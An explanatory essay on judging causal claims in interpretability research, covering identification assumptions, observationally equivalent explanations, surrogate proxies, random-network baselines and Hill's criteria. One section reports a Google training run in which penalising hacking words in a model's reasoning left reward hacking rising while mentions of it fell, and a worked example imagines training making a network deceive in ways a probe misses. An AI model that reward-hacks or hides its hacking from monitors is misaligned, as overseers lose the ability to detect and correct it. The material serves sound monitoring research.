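Xun also found that a widely copied set of Pythia-2.8B checkpoints contained identical weights under different step numbers, and used a version without this error. Users separately reported that the files were the same from step 0 to step 6,300. A researcher using those files would see no change for thousands of steps and then many changes at once, so structures and abilities that had developed at different times would seem to appear together.

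## Judging how much causal weight indirect evidence can bear

Interpretability papers often word their findings more strongly than the evidence allows. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the level of evidence for each claim, from association to counterfactual, with the level its wording suggests. For roughly half of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher level than the evidence reached. They call these potential gaps rather than errors because the count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use without meaning anything causal.

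### Saying exactly what the claim is

Joshi and colleagues want every such claim to specify three things: an estimand, the kind of intervention it refers to, and an equivalence class, meaning the set of explanations the available data can't tell apart. In their earlier example of a layer whose activations predict refusal, the set contains at least two explanations. Replacing those activations might lower the refusal rate by 60 percentage points under one and not at all under another. If every explanation in the set gave the same value for the effect, the data would identify it, even if nobody could say which explanation was right.

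A causal claim needs to specify the kind of intervention, because the same explanation can hold under mild changes and fail under severe ones. Asiaee considers tests in which each internal variable of a simplified model has probability p of being replaced with its value on another input. With ten variables, an average of one is replaced at p = 0.1 and five at p = 0.5. A simplified model that matches the network at p = 0.1 may not match it at p = 0.5, so a fidelity score means little without the value of p.

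The table compares what common kinds of evidence support with what researchers tend to conclude from them. It is based on cases that Joshi and colleagues discuss.

| Evidence | What it supports | What people tend to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts a concept from the activations | The concept is decodable | The network computes with the concept |
| A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations well | This is one sparse description of them | Its features are the network's own concepts |
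| A written description predicts when a feature is active | The description separates active from inactive cases | The feature stands for that concept |
| Removing a circuit (a group of connected components) changes the output | This removal matters on the tested prompts | This is the mechanism |
| Steering along a direction changes behaviour | The direction gives some control | The network represents the concept along it |

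How much ambiguity about the features is tolerable depends on their use. A detector only has to separate positive cases from negative ones, so it still works if the data leave the features mixed in an unknown but reversible linear way, because a linear probe can undo the mixing. Steering may only require knowing which group of directions belongs to a concept, but editing a single stored fact requires separating the individual elements.

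### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, turn similar concerns into rules for publication. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where authors normally say at the start why their data should reveal a causal effect. A paper would have to:

1. say in the abstract whether it claims a cause or only an association;
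2. name the identification strategy behind any causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each;
4. for each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions change if the key assumptions are false.

The study of skin-lesion classifiers shows what this would involve. Its causal claim is that asymmetry affects the melanoma score. It tests whether the two are dependent among images with the same diagnosis, and its core assumption is that the diagnosis is their only common cause. Two classifier outputs failed the archive-position test, which checks this assumption. If the assumption is false, the study supports only the weaker conclusion that the classifier uses asymmetry or something that varies with it. Writing this down takes one paragraph and lets readers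 see which part to challenge.

Lin and Liu's main complaint is that papers use validation in place of identification. Validation measures how well an explanation does on a test, such as how much of a behaviour a circuit reproduces. Identification is the argument that only the right explanation would do so well. For example, the direction tested in the three-unit network described earlier passed its patching test perfectly, although it combined two units that the network doesn't normally use.

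In an audit of ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and related methods, none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in passing. Five treated a validation score as causal support, and three more did so in part. The other two kept validation and identification separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the audit can't show how common the practice is. A second audit covered 30 papers with two coders. Again, neither coder found a section dedicated to assumptions in any paper, but they worked from abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had one. The second result therefore adds little to the first. The coders also disagreed a lot. They gave the same answer on how far papers disclosed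 their assumptions for 57% of papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.43 for substitution, and Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers at fault, depending on how they settled the disagreements.

Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement strengthens their case, since clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to code consistently. But the low agreement could equally mean that the coding rules were vague or that abstracts don't contain the necessary information. The rules for causal inference don't depend on the audit, because a causal conclusion from observational data needs assumptions whether or not most papers state them.

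### Explanations that fit the same observations

More data of the same kind can't narrow down a set of explanations that all predict the same observations. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues demonstrate this in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) with images of three handwritten digits. If the first digit is small (0 to 4), it selects the left of the other two, and if it is large (5 to 9), it selects the right. The task is to say whether the selected digit is large. In the training images, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so a network that reads colours gives the same answers on them as one that reads shapes.

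Image classifiers trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. When Khanzadeh and colleagues edited a single digit, the classifiers' outputs differed from the shape rule's on 26% of the edits, the same rate as for a pure colour rule. The classifiers had learned to use colour, and no test on ordinary images could have revealed this. When one digit in ten had a random colour, the rate fell to 3% with enough training data.

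Wherever two explanations disagree about the effect of an edit, any prediction is wrong under at least one of them. If they disagree on 26% of edits, a researcher who can't tell them apart from the observations will be wrong on at least 13% of edits if one of the two explanations is true. More images or better analysis would not lower this bound. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a general version of it.

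They then ask how many interventions it takes to become sure about the rest. Their procedure starts with every candidate explanation that fits the observations. It looks for permitted interventions for which at least two candidates predict different results, tries the least resource-intensive one on the network, and discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong. It repeats this until no permitted intervention can distinguish the remaining candidates.

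In a simpler invented example, each image contains one digit. Under rule A the network answers yes if the digit is large, under rule B if it is red, and under rule C only if it is both. All three rules give the same answers on ordinary images. We paint a large digit green and the network answers no, which eliminates A. If we only care about changing the colour of large digits, we can stop testing, because B and C give the same answer for every such edit. We can then predict the network's response without knowing which of the two rules it follows. If we also care about painting small digits red, we need another test, because B and C give different answers for those edits.

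A certificate is guaranteed to be correct if the true explanation was among the initial candidates. Khanzadeh and colleagues audited 18 networks on ten images each, using an average of 13.6 edits per image. The condition held for 96% of the images, and every certificate for those images was correct. For the other images, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

The procedure can't detect on its own that the condition has failed. In three of the networks, the component that selects a digit ignored an internal unit that every candidate explanation relied on. All the candidates predicted the same result from changing that unit, so trying the change would not have helped the procedure choose between them. With the widest range of interventions, which included changes to that unit, 97% of runs ended with a false certificate. Twenty more random interventions exposed 69% of these. Rare faults take many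 random checks to find. A 95% chance of catching an explanation that is wrong for 5% of interventions requires about 60 checks, because 0.95⁶⁰ is just under 0.05.

A researcher who can't intervene at all can't guarantee that a causal claim is correct, but can still list the rival explanations and look for naturally occurring cases on which they disagree, such as an occasional green 8 when most 8s are another color. The list may omit a confounder that nobody has thought of, in which case agreement among the listed explanations is no reassurance.

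### Testing a proxy

Medical researchers have long used proxies, called surrogate endpoints, in place of outcomes that take years to observe. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for when a trial can rely on one. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The treatment must affect S, it must affect T, and S must predict T. The fourth criterion is much stricter:

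P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The surrogate has to account for the treatment's whole effect, meaning that once we know the surrogate, also knowing who received the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome.

Drugs for irregular heartbeats show why a strong correlation isn't enough. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, and two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

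For a network, the treatment could be a new round of training, the surrogate a probe for deception, and the outcome actual deception. Suppose that before training the probe flags 50% of replies, and that 80% of the flagged replies and 10% of the others are deceptive, for an overall rate of 45%. After training, the probe flags only 20%. If the fourth criterion holds, deception has fallen to 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. But if training has also made the network deceive in ways the probe misses, so that 40% of unflagged replies are now deceptive, the rate is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%, slightly higher than before training, even though the probe flags less than half as many replies.

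The fourth criterion is hard to establish because it requires showing that there is no difference, and a small study will often miss a real one. Checking it also requires measuring the true outcome in at least some cases. A probe that passes for one kind of training may fail for another.

Something similar happened at Google, which accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Google treats shortcuts as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone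 using those words as a proxy would have concluded instead that hacking had dropped sharply.

A switch from open to silent hacking can't explain most of the 61% drop. For every 100 hacks at the start, the reasoning mentioned about 89. If hacks rose by 26%, it mentioned 63.6% of 126, or about 80, at the end, which is a fall of only 10%. The rest of the drop must have another source, such as fewer words about each hack. The signs of hacking in the solutions are also a proxy.

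In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Both experiments were small, and neither trained a released model, but they show that a proxy's accuracy can depend on how the proxy is used in training. Testing a proxy on one version of a network therefore doesn't show whether it will work on the next. Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that indirect pressure may still be making written reasoning harder to monitor.

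A less demanding test is to apply the same measurement to networks with random weights. Neuroscientists saw why such checks matter in 2009, when Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" spots in its brain. They had tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests. Interpretability methods also search through thousands of components, and Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automatic descriptions of features can score well even on random structure.

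To run the test, a researcher repeats the whole procedure, including any search for the best layer or feature, on several untrained networks with the same architecture. If the trained network outscores all of 19 untrained ones, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 20. On accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer barely beat its untrained counterpart.

Passing a comparison with a random network shows that the measurement reflects something learned, but not that the trained network uses it. Failing doesn't show that the trained network leaves the information unused. For example, a measurement of which word the network is reading can fail because even a random network carries that information, yet a trained network certainly uses it.

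Results should also hold when the analysis changes slightly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 and two small Llama models, using 100 resampled versions of each data set and varying the settings. They found that small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 50 of them shared, score 50/150, or 0.33.

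Some of the instability also appeared in exact measurements on single prompts, where the effect of a connection varied considerably from one prompt to the next. An average over a few prompts is therefore a rough estimate even with real interventions. Unstable results count against calling any one circuit the mechanism, but that circuit may still have an effect, because a network may have several routes to the same answer.

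### Combining several lines of evidence

Few indirect findings are convincing alone, and researchers naturally want to add them up. Bayes' rule says how. For a hypothesis H and findings E₁ and E₂, the odds after seeing both are

odds(H) × P(E₁ | H)/P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | H, E₁)/P(E₂ | not H, E₁)

Suppose the odds that a feature causes refusals start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Two findings are each three times as likely if the feature causes refusals as if it doesn't. If the findings are independent, the odds become 1/4 × 3 × 3 = 9/4, a probability of 69%. If the second only repeats the first, it adds no evidence, and the odds become 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, a probability of 43%. If they partly overlap, the probability falls in between. For example, it is 53% if, once we know the first finding, the second is still 1.5 times as likely if the feature causes refusals as if it doesn't.

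The error grows quickly with the number of findings. If ten probes on the same layer all repeat one result, the probability is still 43%, but someone who treats them as independent will multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and be practically certain.

Two findings overlap when the same flaw could have produced both. In Büchner and colleagues' study of facial symmetry, the difference in cameras between patients and healthy volunteers can't explain the result for the artificial faces, so the second test adds a lot on that point. But paralysis on one side of the face probably weakens a smile, as the edit did. A classifier that responds only to the strength of the smile could therefore have produced both results, so their agreement is no evidence against that explanation.

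The ratios can be estimated rather than guessed. In the study of skin lesions, the test flagged about 3% of the combinations involving uninformative features, such as the lesion's angle in the image. If the test also flags 60% of the features that a classifier uses (an assumed figure), a positive result favours use by about 18 to 1. That ratio is too high for asymmetry, which varies with other signs of melanoma much more than the angle does, so false alarms are probably more common. Negative controls that resemble the suspected cause give a more accurate ratio.

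### What carries over from epidemiology

Epidemiologists faced the same problem with smoking. In 1965, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations that help in deciding whether an association is causal. He regarded none of them as either necessary or conclusive. Their value changes when the subject is a network:

| Consideration | Question | Value for a network |
|---|---|---|
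| Strength | Is the association large? | Low, because common causes can be very strong |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | High if the studies don't share flaws |
| Specificity | Does the cause go with one particular effect? | Low, because one unit often serves several concepts |
| Temporality | Does the cause come first? | Essential, but often guaranteed by the order of layers |
| Gradient | Does more of the cause go with more of the effect? | Modest, because a confounder can produce it too |
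| Plausibility | Is there a credible mechanism? | High if the weights reveal it |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit other known facts? | High, because the weights can rule out a route |
| Experiment | Does changing the cause change the effect? | Highest, including natural experiments |
| Analogy | Do similar causes have similar effects? | Modest, as when small models stand in for large ones |

Of Hill's criteria for inferring causation, strength of association loses the most value as evidence when applied to neural networks. Hill pointed out that chimney sweeps had once died of scrotal cancer at some 200 times the rate of workers not exposed to tar or mineral oil, and it is hard to imagine a hidden difference between the groups large enough to explain that. In a network, it is much easier to imagine a hidden common cause strong enough to explain a large association, so E-values, which measure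 how strong such a cause would have to be, are weaker evidence there.

Agreement among many models is weaker evidence of a cause if the models trained on the same data or come from the same developer. A dose-response relationship is stronger evidence when an experimenter produces it, for example by steering at several strengths, although saturation can hide a real effect and strong edits can damage the network.

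Plausibility and coherence, however, provide much stronger evidence when the weights are available. Hill warned that what seems biologically plausible depends on the knowledge of the day, and the weights add to that knowledge. In the three-unit network, for example, a weight of zero rules out any effect of the first unit, however well it predicts the output. Such clear cases are rare in large networks, where nearly everything connects to nearly everything else, and researchers can't look for them in a closed model.

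Hill's list has no scoring system, and counting how many considerations a claim satisfies would be a mistake. Each consideration supports a causal claim only to the extent that rival explanations predict something different. A confounder can produce a strong, consistent and graded association as readily as a cause can, so finding all three features may barely change the odds between the two explanations.

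### Is all this necessary if the proxy works?

Some researchers reject the demand for identification. Joshi and colleagues discuss a proposal by Neel Nanda and others to judge interpretability by its usefulness. Researchers would choose a measurable task on which success would mean progress towards the real goal, then see which methods do well. Steering can induce refusals and probes can predict sentiment without a proof that the concept is unique. This view also usefully directs attention away from internal scores that are weak evidence of what a network has learned, such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations.

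Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the chosen task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the task but fail at the goal. They cite sparse autoencoder probes that failed on new kinds of data, and model edits that no longer held when someone rephrased the question. In their view, a theory of what can be identified from the data would predict such failures.

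The reply is strongest where nobody can check the real goal. A company that uses a probe to filter spam will soon hear about its mistakes and can refit it without any theory of why it works, but a company that uses one to detect deception may never learn what it missed. Still, an identification proof shows only what follows if certain assumptions hold, and as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, whether they still hold when people use the model is a practical question. Testing the proxy on deliberately different data may reveal as much as a proof does, and for a claim that is only about detection, it is usually the better use of time.

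Lin and Liu's rules allow this because they apply only to papers that make causal claims. An engineer can, without listing assumptions, report that a probe detects deception with a certain accuracy on certain data. Lin and Liu also concede that such lists could become a formality, and suggest that reviewers check whether authors state what evidence would count against each assumption.

### Who decides what the variables are?

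A more fundamental objection is that causal methods require someone to choose the variables first. The mathematics can't determine whether "honesty" is one variable or several, or whether a model's reasoning should be divided into words, sentences or steps. People decide by looking at examples and judging whether the definition captures what they mean. On this view, a formally correct analysis can still concern a meaningless quantity.

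In a paper discussed on Judea Pearl's blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman object to studies of how obesity affects mortality because the studies don't specify an intervention on body weight. Diet, exercise and surgery may change a person's weight by the same amount but their life expectancy by different amounts, in which case "the effect of obesity" has no single value. Setting honesty to high in a network is similarly ambiguous, because different ways of doing it may have different effects.

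Pearl holds that do(X = x) has a meaning within a causal model even if nobody can say how to carry it out. This works for a unit in a network, where the weights supply the causal model, but applying it to honesty requires first deciding which activations honesty consists of. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* offers a less abstract criterion, under which an intervention is well defined if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. The choice of variables then depends on the question, but is not arbitrary once the question is fixed. For example, someone who wants to know whether a model will mislead its users needs a different definition of honesty from someone who studies how it stores facts.

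No theorem can confirm that a definition matches what people mean. Researchers have to check this by writing the definition down, having several people apply it to the same examples, and publishing the instructions along with the disagreements. The objection applies equally to direct interventions, so it is no reason to trust indirect evidence less than patching or steering.

Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's taste can still show that a definition is bad. If "harmfulness" is a single cause of refusal, two rewrites of a prompt that raters say raise it by the same amount should change the refusal rate by about the same amount. If one rewrite adds a weapon, the other adds a threat, and only the first makes the model refuse more often, the label covers at least two variables. A study that treats them as one will report an average that depends on how many prompts of each kind it included.
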